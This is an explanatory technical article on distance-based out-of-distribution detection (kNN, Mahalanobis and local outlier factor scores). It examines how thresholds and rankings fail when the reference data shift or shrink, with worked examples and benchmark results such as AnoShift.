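# Distance-based out-of-distribution detection when the reference data changes

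## What distance-based anomaly scores measure

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether a new input resembles the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Distance-based methods compute how far the input lies from a reference set, which is a collection of examples assumed to be normal. This distance is called the distance score, and an input with a high score is treated as anomalous. Engineers use these scores to detect individual odd inputs and to check whether a stream of inputs has changed over time.

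An image classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, assigns every picture to one of those classes, even if none of them fits. For example, it would give one of the 1,000 labels to a picture of a Denison barb, an aquarium fish with no class of its own. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports a Denison barb in ImageNet's own validation set, labelled "electric ray". A detector can help catch such pictures by using the classifier's embeddings. The classifier is a neural network, and an embedding is the list of numbers it computes from a photograph just before it names a class, 2,048 of them in the common ResNet-50 design. Photographs that the network treats alike have embeddings that lie close together. If the operator has stored the embeddings of the training photographs, the detector can measure how far the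 barb's embedding lies from them and flag the picture for a person to check if the distance is large.

### Three scores

The simplest score is the distance from the new input to its k-th closest reference example, with k fixed in advance. Write $z$ for the embedding of the input $x$, and $z_{(k)}$ for its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score is

$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert .$$

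Statisticians had used neighbour distances to find outliers for decades before Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) first applied them to the embeddings of deep classifiers, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They used the distance to the kth closest example, while Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Back to the Basics*, recommended the mean distance to the k closest examples. The choice hardly matters, because Sun and colleagues tried both versions on ImageNet and found that they performed about equally well.

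The kNN score amounts to a rough density estimate. If a ball of radius $r$ around the input holds k of the n reference examples, the density there is about $k/(n\,c\,r^{d})$, where $c\,r^{d}$ is the volume of the ball in $d$ dimensions. A long distance to the k-th neighbour therefore means that the reference set is sparse in that region. The score also depends on n, the number of examples the operator has stored. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the normal data, but using a single threshold assumes that a given distance is equally suspicious everywhere.

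Mahalanobis distance replaces the stored examples with a summary: their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how widely they spread in each direction. The score is the distance to the mean in units of that spread:

$$d_M(x) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)} .$$

Suppose the reference embeddings have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. An input 2 units from the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies along the wide direction and 4 if it lies along the narrow one. With a classifier, researchers usually compute one mean per class and a single covariance matrix for all classes, then take the distance to the nearest class mean. Many papers leave out the square root, which doesn't change how inputs rank.

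The summary assumes that the embeddings of each class follow a multivariate normal distribution and that all classes share the same covariance (Müller and Hein, 2025, *Mahalanobis++*). Real networks often violate both assumptions. Müller and Hein found that the lengths of embeddings from SwinV2-B, a strong image model, varied far more than the fitted normal distributions would allow. Sun and colleagues' own embeddings failed a formal test of normality. The advantage of the summary is that the detector needs only the means and one matrix at run time. A kNN detector has to search individual stored examples, which *ReMaD* (2026) considers a drawback for large datasets. Fast search software keeps the added time modest, though. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, the full search raised the time per image from about 7 to about 10 milliseconds.

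The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, drops the idea that one distance means the same thing everywhere. It compares the density around an input with the density around that input's neighbours. Let $r_k(y)$ be the distance from a reference example $y$ to its own k-th neighbour, and let $N_k(x)$ be the k nearest neighbours of $x$. Then

$$\text{reach}_k(x,y)=\max\{r_k(y),\ \lVert x-y\rVert\}, \qquad \text{lrd}_k(x)=\frac{1}{\text{mean}_{y\in N_k(x)}\ \text{reach}_k(x,y)},$$

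$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{\text{mean}_{y\in N_k(x)}\ \text{lrd}_k(y)}{\text{lrd}_k(x)} .$$

The "reachability distance" in the first formula is the ordinary distance with a lower limit, which reduces random fluctuation among very close points. The second formula converts this distance into a local density, and the third divides the neighbours' density by the input's. A value near 1 means that the input's surroundings are about as dense as its neighbours'.

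A reference set might contain a tight cluster, where neighbours lie 0.1 apart, and a loose one, where they lie 1.0 apart. An input 0.5 away from the tight cluster has a kNN score of 0.5 and a LOF of about 5. An ordinary member of the loose cluster has a kNN score of 1.0 and a LOF of about 1. The kNN score therefore ranks the ordinary member as more anomalous than the input near the tight cluster, and LOF reverses that order. LOF relies on normal inputs being about as crowded as their neighbours. Its values are hard to interpret on their own, because 1.1 can mark an outlier in one dataset while 2 is unremarkable in another.

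### From a score to an alarm

A score alone flags nothing. The standard procedure for the kNN score runs as follows.

1. Run every reference example through the network once and store its embedding.
2. Divide each embedding by its length, so that all of them lie on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Take normal examples that are not in the reference set, treat them the same way, find their nearest neighbours in the store and compute their scores.
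4. Set the threshold at a high quantile of those scores, typically the 95th percentile. (Ranking a new score among the held-out ones also gives a p-value, for users who want more than a yes or no.)
5. Embed and normalise each new input, score it, and flag it if the score exceeds the threshold.

Sun and colleagues found that the method depends on step 2. Without it, the share of anomalies the method missed on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. In their network, normal photographs had longer embeddings than anomalous ones, so two normal photographs could be far apart just because their embeddings were long.

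The procedure uses no anomalies. The operator chooses a false alarm rate, and the quantile produces roughly that rate if new normal inputs resemble the examples used to set the threshold. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) show the procedure working as intended in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. They used a variant that sets the threshold from each reference example's distance to its own k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. With a target of 1% false alarms, their detectors flagged between 1.0% and 1.7% of 10,000 new radar images prepared in the same way as the reference images, across four networks and three values of k.

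### Ranking well and alarming badly

Researchers mostly evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs that the detector flags, depends on the threshold.

Suppose five normal inputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, and four anomalies score 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. There are 20 ways to pair an anomaly with a normal input, and the anomaly scores higher in all but one (0.5 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95. A threshold of 0.45 catches all four anomalies but also flags one of the five normal inputs, a false-alarm rate of 20%.

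AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount. Adding 0.5 to every score, for example, leaves the AUROC at 0.95 but puts every score above the fixed threshold of 0.45, so the detector flags everything.

When anomalies are rare, a threshold can achieve its intended false-alarm rate and still produce mostly false alarms. If 10,000 normal inputs and 10 anomalies arrive in a day, a 5% false-alarm rate produces 500 false alarms, and at best one alarm in 51 is real. Missed anomalies are also common. Rozumnyi and colleagues collected 655 ImageNet validation images whose true subject belongs to none of the 1,000 classes. With one of the strongest classifiers they tried, a variant of Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.842 on these images, but it missed 65% of the anomalies at the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images.

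Papers also commonly report FPR95, the share of anomalies that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal data. FPR stands for "false positive rate", because these papers treat "normal" as the positive class. It is the rate of missed anomalies, and is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, the share of normal data that the detector rejects, which is 5% at that threshold by definition.

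### How the kNN score compares today

Sun and colleagues reported a large improvement by that measure. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet in the ordinary way, the kNN score missed an average of 54.7% of anomalies across four test sets, while Mahalanobis distance missed 87.4%. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, they used a network trained to pull pictures of the same class together. In that test, kNN missed 11.1% of anomalies and LOF missed 40.1%.

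Later results reversed kNN's lead over Mahalanobis distance. Müller and Hein applied the normalising step to Mahalanobis distance as well and named the result Mahalanobis++. Averaged over 44 ImageNet models, kNN missed 48.9% of anomalies, plain Mahalanobis distance 42.5% and Mahalanobis++ 34.9%. The choice of network evidently matters a great deal. On one of the 44, a ResNet-50 trained to pull same-class pictures together, plain Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5%, kNN 47.0% and Mahalanobis++ 44.5%. The lack of normalisation may explain part of the wide earlier gap, but it can't explain all of it, because Sun and colleagues' kNN detector also beat a Mahalanobis detector that works on normalised embeddings, by 25 points.

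Results from 2026 mostly agree with Müller and Hein. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured an average AUROC of 0.842 for kNN and 0.873 for Mahalanobis++ over 11 ImageNet models, even though they gave kNN the value of k that worked best on the test data. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.794 and 0.793. On the 655 images of Rozumnyi and colleagues, kNN had a higher miss rate than Mahalanobis++ with all eight classifiers, by 6 to 15 points. The kNN score has become a standard baseline, and researchers still build on it. For example, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, multiply it by a factor computed from an earlier stage of the network.

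All of these ImageNet and CIFAR comparisons take the reference set and the normal test images from the same collection, which is rarely possible for a deployed detector.

### Kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and correct label stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) writes this as a change in $P(X)$ but not in $P(Y \mid X)$. In semantic shift, classes appear that are absent from the reference set. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates the difference with a recognition system. Encountering a bicycle for the first time is semantic shift, while having to work at night among familiar objects is covariate shift.

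A classifier should decline to label an object from a new class, because every label available to it is wrong, but it should usually still try to label a familiar object in poor light. A distance score is a single number that can't separate these cases, since either kind of shift can raise it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) documented this problem in detectors meant to find new classes. They relied heavily on covariate shift, and their performance dropped significantly once the normal test data included altered pictures of known classes.

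Whether a shift is harmful is a separate question, which depends on how the shift affects the monitored model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful when the model's expected loss rises excessively above its level under the conditions in which the model is known to work. A benign shift leaves the model about as accurate as before. Measuring the loss requires correct labels, which are often late or missing in deployment (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). Operators therefore track the inputs instead, but a change in the inputs does not reveal its effect on the model. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes a measure of how much two distributions differ as "unsigned", meaning that it gives the size of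 the change but does not show whether accuracy fell.

In a radar experiment by Rainey and colleagues, the detectors flagged a benign change in the images. The researchers trained their classifiers on simulated radar images with heavy artificial noise and built the reference set from noisy images too. They then tested the detectors and classifiers on the simulated images without the noise. The kNN detectors, with k = 1, flagged between 48% and 92% of these clean images, depending on the network, even though the classifiers labelled 91% to 99% of them correctly.

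### One mismatch, seen from two sides

The source is the distribution behind the original reference set, and the target is the distribution of the data the detector now receives. A reference mismatch occurs when the reference set fails to describe normal target data. This can happen because normal data change while the reference set stays the same, as when a factory replaces a machine and the normal hum changes. It can also happen because somebody changes the reference set, for instance by loading recordings from another factory.

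A distance-based anomaly score depends only on where an input lies relative to the reference data, so a change in the inputs and a change in the reference data can produce the same score. Suppose the reference set holds three temperature readings, 20, 21 and 22 degrees, and an input's score is its distance to the nearest one. If normal readings drift up to 25, a normal input scores 3. If readings stay at 21 but a technician replaces the reference set with 24, 25 and 26, a normal input also scores 3. An operator who sees only the score cannot tell which change happened, or whether the reading was a true anomaly.

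A shift in the inputs gives the monitored classifier data unlike its training data, so it may start to fail. When only the reference set changes, the detector raises alarms even though the classifier's inputs, and therefore its accuracy, have not changed.

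## What happens to the distances when the reference comes from another distribution

Let $q$ be the density of the reference data and $p$ the density of current normal data. The detector is well matched when $q = p$. When they differ, much of the change in the scores follows from simple geometry.

### The score follows the reference density

Solving the earlier kNN density estimate for the radius gives the distance to expect at an input $x$. Let $V$ be the volume of a ball of radius 1 (the earlier $c$), and let $d$ be the intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of directions in which the data really vary near $x$, which is often far below the length of the embedding. As long as the density is roughly constant inside the ball, the distance to the k-th nearest of $n$ reference examples is

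$$r_k(x) \approx \left(\frac{k}{n\,V\,q(x)}\right)^{1/d}.$$

The density $p$ doesn't appear in this formula, so with $n$ and $k$ fixed, the kNN score ranks inputs by how rare they are in the reference set, regardless of how common they are in present normal data. *CDF Transform-Shift* (Zhu, Carman and colleagues, 2018) states that a single threshold can catch every anomaly without a false alarm only if the smallest k-th neighbour distance among the anomalies exceeds the largest among the normal points. Under a mismatch, $q$ must therefore be lower at every anomaly than at every input that is normal today.

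That condition is easy to break. Suppose a microphone monitors a machine that ran at high speed for 99% of the reference recordings and at low speed for 1%, and that the sounds of the two speeds are equally spread out. The reference density is then 99 times lower around the low-speed sounds. In ten dimensions, their neighbour distances are $99^{1/10}$, or about 1.58, times as long as those of the high-speed sounds. A fault that lies where the reference density is a tenth of the high-speed level has distances about 1.26 times as long. If the factory switches to running the machine mostly at low speed, most normal sounds will have longer neighbour distances than the fault.

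The formula fails where $q$ is zero because it predicts an infinite distance. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, cover this case by treating the k-th neighbour distance as an estimate of the radius of the smallest ball around $x$ that holds a share $k/n$ of the distribution. As $n$ grows with $k$ fixed, that share approaches zero and the ball shrinks until it only touches the region where reference data occur, so the distance approaches the gap between $x$ and that region. In the earlier thermometer example, a reading of 25 degrees would still be three degrees from the nearest reference reading after a million more were added between 20 and 22.

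### How much longer the distances become on average

Compare two reference sets of equal size, one drawn from $p$ and one from $q$. Taking logarithms of the formula for each and subtracting removes $k$, $n$ and $V$:

$$\log r^{(q)}_k(x) - \log r^{(p)}_k(x) \approx \frac{1}{d}\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The average of $\log\,(p/q)$ over present normal data is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, a standard measure of how poorly $q$ describes data from $p$. Replacing a matching reference with a mismatched one therefore raises the mean log distance by about $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)/d$. The divergence is positive unless the distributions agree, so a mismatch lengthens the distances on average, although it can shorten them for inputs where $q$ exceeds $p$.

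Statisticians use the same relation in the other direction, to estimate the divergence from distances. Wang, Kulkarni and Verdú (2009), in *Divergence estimation for multidimensional densities via κ-nearest-neighbor distances*, introduced an estimator of this kind and proved that it converges to the true divergence as the samples grow. Take $N$ points from $p$ and $M$ points from $q$. For each point from $p$, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the distance to its k-th neighbour among the other points from $p$, and $\nu_i$ the distance to its k-th neighbour among the points from $q$. The estimate, in the form given by Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, is

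$$\hat{D} = \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\nu_i}{\varepsilon_i} + \ln\frac{M}{N-1}.$$

The last term corrects for unequal sample sizes and vanishes when $M = N-1$, which leaves $d$ times the mean log ratio of the distances. The estimator works even with $k$ fixed at a small number. *Kernels on Sample Sets via Nonparametric Divergence Estimates* (2012) notes that the density estimates behind it do not converge unless $k$ grows with the sample. But the noise in the two log densities has the same average, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

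For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 in every direction and means a distance $\delta$ apart, the divergence is $\delta^2/2$. With $\delta = 2$ and $d = 10$, the divergence is 2, so the mean log distance rises by $2/10 = 0.2$ and a typical distance grows by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. The same shift multiplies distances by 2.72 in two dimensions and by only 1.04 in fifty. A small factor can still matter, because distances among normal inputs also vary less in higher dimensions. In the ten-dimensional case, the log distance among the reference's own inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so the shift raises the average score by nearly one standard deviation. A threshold meant to give 5% false alarms then gives about 21%.

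The divergence measures how much longer the distances are than they would be with a reference that matches the current normal data. An operator's threshold is based on a different comparison, with the distances from old normal data to the old reference. The two comparisons agree when the distribution moves without changing shape, but otherwise they can give opposite results. Suppose the reference has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and normal data have since narrowed to 0.5 around the same mean. Distances are then about 37% longer than with a matching reference, yet about 31% shorter than the ones used to set the threshold. False alarms nearly disappear, but the detector misses more anomalies, because an input can lie well outside the narrowed normal range and still be close to many old reference examples.

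### When the large-sample formula misleads

All of this assumes that the ball reaching the k-th neighbour is small compared with the scale on which the density changes. This is rarely true in ten dimensions. With 10,000 reference examples from the ten-dimensional normal distribution and $k = 1$, the ball around a typical point has a radius of about 1.5, which is larger than the distribution's standard deviation. Shrinking that radius to 0.1 would require about $6\times10^{15}$ examples.

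For modest shifts, the formula remains fairly accurate despite this. With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 2$, the radius expected to contain one of them grows from 1.51 at a typical source point to 1.77 at a typical target point, a factor of 1.18, while the formula predicts 1.22. At $\delta = 5$ the factor is about 2.1, and the formula predicts 3.5. At $\delta = 10$ the formula predicts 148, which is impossible, because moving every reference example by 10 units cannot lengthen any neighbour distance by more than 10, so a distance of 1.5 can grow at most about eightfold. For large shifts, the growth depends on how far the data have moved, as with the gap in the thermometer example, and an operator can infer little about its size from the density ratio.

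Zhao and Lai worked out how quickly the estimator's error shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. Where data have sharp boundaries, the nearest-neighbour ball extends past the edge, so the density estimate is too low. In smooth distributions with tails, most of the error comes from sparse regions, where neighbours are too far away to describe the local density. For two normal distributions with different means, the bound on the bias falls roughly as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. In ten dimensions that is $n^{-1/6}$, so halving the bound takes 64 times as many examples. Their simulations in one, two and three dimensions gave exponents of 0.68, 0.47 and 0.36, close to the predicted 0.67, 0.50 and 0.40. Their guarantee for the random error doesn't cover normal distributions with different means, because the ratio $p/q$ has no upper limit.

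### Thin coverage and missing coverage

The divergence is also infinite or undefined in some situations where a distance score still behaves reasonably. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, proposed a measure that handles these. They were studying how much labelled source data help a classifier on target data, but the measure is about neighbourhoods and carries over to distances. Write $P(B)$ and $Q(B)$ for the shares of the target and reference distributions inside a ball $B$ of radius $r$ around a target point. The transfer exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which

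$$Q(B) \;\ge\; C\,P(B)\left(\frac{r}{\Delta}\right)^{\gamma}$$

holds around essentially every target point and at every radius up to $\Delta$, the width of the whole space, for some constant $C$ above zero. In plain terms, $\gamma$ measures how fast the reference runs out, compared with the target, as one zooms in on a place where target data occur.

If the target is never more than, for example, 20 times as dense as the reference, $\gamma$ is 0 and distances are at most about $20^{1/d}$ times as long as with a matching reference. If the reference fills a square and the target lies on a line through it, halving the radius of a small ball around a target point halves the target's share and quarters the reference's share, so $\gamma = 1$. Distances still shrink as the reference grows, but more slowly than with a matching reference. If instead the reference lies on the line and the target fills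 the square, $\gamma$ is infinite, because most target points have a gap around them that no number of reference examples can close.

A reference distribution can stand in for a narrower target, though with longer distances, but not for a broader one. The transfer exponent and the divergence don't depend on where the anomalies are, so the operator can't use either to predict how anomalies will rank.

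### Three failures in one example

The threshold and the ranking can fail separately, as the following example with anomalies shows. The reference is a ten-dimensional normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1 in every direction. The score is the squared distance to its mean, which here equals the squared Mahalanobis distance. A kNN detector with a very large reference set would rank inputs the same way, because this $q$ falls steadily with distance from the mean. The anomalies have the same spread as the normal inputs, but their centre lies 4 units away.

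When the normal data match the reference, a threshold of 18.3 flags 5% of the normal data and 79% of the anomalies. The AUROC is 0.955. Then the normal data move 5 units in one direction, and the anomalies stay 4 units from the new centre of the normal data.

| Position of the anomalies | Normal inputs flagged | Anomalies flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 5% | 79% | 0.955 |
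| After it, at right angles to the shift | 96% | over 99% | 0.82 |
| After it, back toward the reference | 96% | 8% | 0.01 |
| After it, farther out in the same direction | 96% | nearly 100% | above 0.99 |

The first failure is that the detector flags many normal inputs as anomalies, because their mean squared distance rises from 10 to 35 while the threshold stays at 18.3. These false alarms occur regardless of where the anomalies lie, and raising the threshold would prevent them.

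Changing the threshold can't fix the second failure, the fall in AUROC from 0.955 to 0.82 for anomalies at right angles to the shift. Their mean score still exceeds that of the normal inputs by 16, but the standard deviation of the normal scores grows from 4.5 to 11.0, so the two groups are less well separated. The standard deviation grows because a normal input that varies by $z$ along the direction of the shift contributes $(5+z)^2 = 25 + 10z + z^2$ to the score, and the term $10z$ turns ordinary variation into large differences in score.

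In the third failure, the ranking is reversed. Anomalies that lie back toward the reference are centred only 1 unit from the reference mean, while the normal inputs are centred 5 units away. The detector therefore flags 96% of the normal inputs and 8% of the anomalies. The AUROC is 0.01, so the score still separates the groups almost perfectly, but with the sign reversed. An operator without labelled anomalies cannot know that the sign needs flipping, and flipping it before the shift would have ruined a good detector. Such anomalies are plausible because a fault in a new machine might make it sound like the old one.

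Subtracting the mean of the new normal data from every input restores the threshold's original behaviour and the AUROC of 0.955, because the shift in this example moved the data without destroying any information.

### Ten years of network traffic

*AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark built from the Kyoto-2006+ dataset, is the best-known record of such an inversion in real data. The data come from a network at Kyoto University that ran honeypots, computers set up to attract attackers, from November 2006 to December 2015. Nearly all traffic to a honeypot is hostile. Normal traffic came from a separate server that handled e-mail and DNS requests, which look up the address for a domain name. Each connection has 14 features, such as its duration, the type of service and the number of bytes sent.

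The researchers trained each detector on normal traffic from 2006 to 2010. They tested it on held-out traffic from the same years, on traffic from 2011 to 2013, and on traffic from 2014 to 2015, keeping each year's natural proportion of attacks. The AUROCs below are averages over the years in each period. LUNAR is a neural network that learns an anomaly score from neighbour distances. Deep SVDD measures the distance to a centre in a learned embedding, and an autoencoder scores an input by its reconstruction error.

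| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOF | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.350 |
| LUNAR | 0.858 | 0.490 | 0.282 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.927 | 0.870 | 0.345 |
| Autoencoder | 0.810 | 0.441 | 0.200 |

In the last period, the best of the eleven detectors scored 0.504, which is about chance. Most scored well below chance, so they tended to rate attacks as more normal than the normal traffic.

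Dragoi and colleagues also measured the distances between whole years of data, and the result resembles the third failure in the Gaussian example. Normal traffic from 2014 and 2015 lay far from the normal traffic used in training, while attacks from those years lay close to it. One likely cause is a jump in the share of DNS traffic, from 4% in 2013 to 37% in 2014. When they scored a language-model detector year by year on the full data, its AUROC fell at the same time, from 0.867 in 2013 to 0.241 in 2014, and then rose to 0.388 in 2015. The detector had performed steadily for seven years before the drop.

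Much of the autoencoder's apparent decline in 2011 to 2013 was due to preprocessing. The researchers had sorted three numerical features into bins, and when they left those features as they were, its AUROC for those years rose from 0.441 to 0.868. The collapse in 2014 and 2015 depended less on binning. Without it, the autoencoder still reached only 0.308, although two simpler methods that look for extreme feature values rose to about 0.60.

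The second result comes from classifiers trained with labelled attacks. XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, fell from 0.998 on the training years to 0.387 on the last period. It doesn't measure distance to a reference set, so distance scoring alone can't explain the drop. The features that marked an attack in 2010 seem to have indicated something else by 2014. That change goes beyond covariate shift, and correcting the distances would not necessarily fix it.

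### Later evidence from photographs, tables and logs

*ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which the task was to find defects in photographs of manufactured objects. The detector cuts each photograph into 256 patches, embeds them with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and measures each patch's distance to the nearest patch from a normal photograph. The photograph's score is the mean of its five largest distances. On photographs of bottles, the AUROC was 1.00. Muhamath then added random noise to the normal test photographs and left the defective ones clean. The AUROC fell to 0.74, and a threshold set for 5% false alarms flagged every noisy normal photograph.

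A real change of camera would normally add noise to every picture, so leaving the defects clean makes the test harsher. Adding noise to both groups gave almost the same AUROC, though, at 0.73. The kind of object mattered much more, since the same noise lowered the average AUROC on four others (cables, hazelnuts, metal nuts and wood) only from 0.989 to 0.988. The effect of a disturbance of a given size on the ranking can vary widely between objects, depending on how it moves the embeddings relative to the defects.

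Muhamath also tested the detector on photographs of aircraft-engine blades whose lighting, viewpoint, scale and alignment differ between the reference and the test pictures. The overall AUROC was 0.678, but it varied by type of damage, from 0.536 for ablation to 0.889 for breakdown. The normal pictures were the same in every comparison, so the differences come from the defects. Some types may be harder to see, but we would also expect this pattern if the shift made anomalies harder to detect in some directions than in others.

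In *When Normality Shifts*, Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) split the normal rows of 15 tabular datasets into clusters and trained detectors only on rows from the largest one. The test data contained further rows from that cluster, all the other normal clusters and the anomalies. LOF averaged an AUROC of 0.635 and LUNAR 0.671. On cardiotocography, a set of fetal heart recordings, both fell below chance, to 0.476 and 0.409. The averages don't show how much the missing clusters lowered performance, because the datasets also differ in how hard their anomalies are to find. The scores below 0.5 are more informative, because they mean the detectors tended to rank normal rows as more anomalous than the actual anomalies.

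A detector can also rank anomalies well on new data but raise too few alarms because its threshold is too strict. *RankShift* (2026) describes a detector for categorical records that doesn't use distances. The researchers set it up on normal entries from the first half of several computer logs and tested it on the second half. On one of them, Thunderbird, it had an AUROC of 0.983 but caught only 21% of the anomalies at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. If both figures describe the same test data, the actual false-alarm rate was at most about 2%, because a higher rate at a threshold that misses 79% of the anomalies would put the AUROC below 0.983. The threshold was therefore too strict for the later data, either because normal scores had fallen, as they do when normal data become less spread out, or because the calibration was cautious from the start.

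## How the size of the reference set changes the score

Storing more or fewer reference examples can make a threshold wrong even if the data distribution stays the same. The expected neighbour distance scales as $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of reference examples and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension. Cutting the reference set from 1,000,000 examples to 10,000 while keeping k the same therefore multiplies the distances by about $100^{1/d}$, which is 10 in two dimensions, 1.58 in ten and 1.10 in fifty.

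Percus and Martin (1998), in *Scaling universalities of kth-nearest neighbor distances on closed manifolds*, derived the mean distance for points scattered uniformly over a flat space without edges:

$$\langle r_k\rangle \approx a_d\,\frac{\Gamma(k+1/d)}{\Gamma(k)}\,n^{-1/d}.$$

Here $a_d$ depends only on the dimension, and $\Gamma$ is the usual extension of the factorial to fractions. Because k and n appear in separate factors, a smaller reference set lengthens the distances to the first and fiftieth neighbours in the same proportion. The rule holds only while neighbours are close, as *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates* (2026) also states. Close neighbours are hard to get in high dimensions, because halving the distances takes 4 times as many examples in two dimensions, 1,024 times as many in ten and about $10^{15}$ times as many in fifty. *HomID*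 (2025) likewise finds that the sample size needed for dense coverage grows exponentially with intrinsic dimension.

The factor of 1.10 in fifty dimensions can raise the false-alarm rate as much as the factor of 10 in two. Suppose the density is constant and k is 1. A normal input sets off an alarm when no reference example lies within the threshold distance $t$, which happens with probability $e^{-nVqt^d}$. A 5% false-alarm rate requires $nVqt^d$ to be about 3. If $t$ stays fixed and the reference set shrinks to a hundredth of its size, this quantity falls to 0.03 and the false-alarm rate rises to 97%, whatever the dimension. Halving the reference set raises the rate to 22%, and doubling it lowers the rate to 0.25%. In data with dense and sparse regions, the scores are more spread out, so the effect is weaker. For the ten-dimensional normal distribution in the earlier examples, cutting the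 reference set from 1,000,000 to 10,000 examples raises the rate from 5% to roughly 60%.

The LOF score changes little as the reference set grows because it divides one local density by another, and both rise by a similar factor. Mahalanobis distance doesn't keep shrinking as the reference set grows, but it is unreliable when the number of reference examples, $n$, is small compared with the length of the embedding, $p$. For normally distributed data, the average squared distance of a new normal input exceeds its large-sample value by a factor of about $n/(n-p)$. With embeddings of 2,048 numbers and 4,096 reference examples, the average is about twice its large-sample value. With 2,048 examples or fewer, the covariance matrix has no inverse, so the detector can't compute the score.

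### How k should move with n

The distance formula depends on k and n only through the ratio $k/n$, so an operator who shrinks the reference set can compensate by shrinking k. The table compares three ways to shrink k when the reference set falls from 1,000,000 examples to 10,000.

| Rule for k | k before and after | Growth of distances, d = 2 | d = 10 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 10 and 10 | 10 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
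| Square root of n | 1,000 and 100 | 3.16 | 1.26 | 1.05 |
| Fixed share of n | 1,000 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sun and colleagues found that setting k to a fixed share of the reference set worked well on ImageNet. The best k was 1,000 with all 1.28 million reference images and 10 with a random 1% of them. Cutting the reference set a hundredfold barely affected the ranking. With a network trained to pull same-class pictures together, the detector missed 38.5% of anomalies using the full set and 39.2% using the small one. With an ordinary network, it missed 54.7% and 54.3%.

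These miss rates use a threshold reset for each reference set. The old threshold would still have been wrong, because the distance to the 10th neighbour fluctuates more than the distance to the 1,000th. Under constant density, a threshold that gives 5% false alarms with k = 1,000 gives about 40% with k = 10 and a hundredth of the data, even though the typical distance is the same. It is safer to recompute the threshold whenever n or k changes.

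A larger k makes the score less noisy but also less local. The density estimate behind the score has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{k}$, or 32% at k = 10 and 3% at k = 1,000. The ball that holds k examples also grows with k and may include regions with a different density. Loftsgaarden and Quesenberry suggested k = √n in 1965, as *Model selection of stochastic simulation algorithm based on generalized divergence measures* (2014) recounts. With this choice, k grows faster than the logarithm of n and $k/n$ falls to zero, which are the usual conditions for the estimate to converge.

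A fixed share doesn't meet the second condition, so the score never resolves details that hold less than that share of the data. It still converges to a useful quantity, the radius of the smallest ball around the input that holds the share $k/n$ of the distribution. Gu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the largest error in this radius over all possible inputs shrinks at a rate of about $\sqrt{D\log n/n}$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates. Full density estimation has no comparable guarantee in general. *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* (Zhao and Lai, 2020) shows that when normal data stop at a sharp but unknown edge, more examples reduce the average error, but the largest error does not converge to zero. Detectors already have the most trouble near such an edge, because mild anomalies lie just outside it.

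### The luck of the draw

With a small reference set, k must also be small, so each score depends heavily on which examples the operator happened to collect. The set may also lack whole kinds of normal data. If 1% of normal recordings come from a machine's start-up phase, a random reference set of 100 recordings has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

Kalantary and Khoramdel (2026), in *When More References Hurt*, looked for defects in photographs of steel strip by comparing small patches of each picture with patches from defect-free pictures. Over five random pairs of reference pictures, AUROC averaged 0.784, with a standard deviation of 0.030. Performance at a fixed threshold varied far more. They measured it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are real. F1 averaged 0.098 with a standard deviation of 0.099, so a threshold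 that worked for one pair of pictures could be nearly useless for another.

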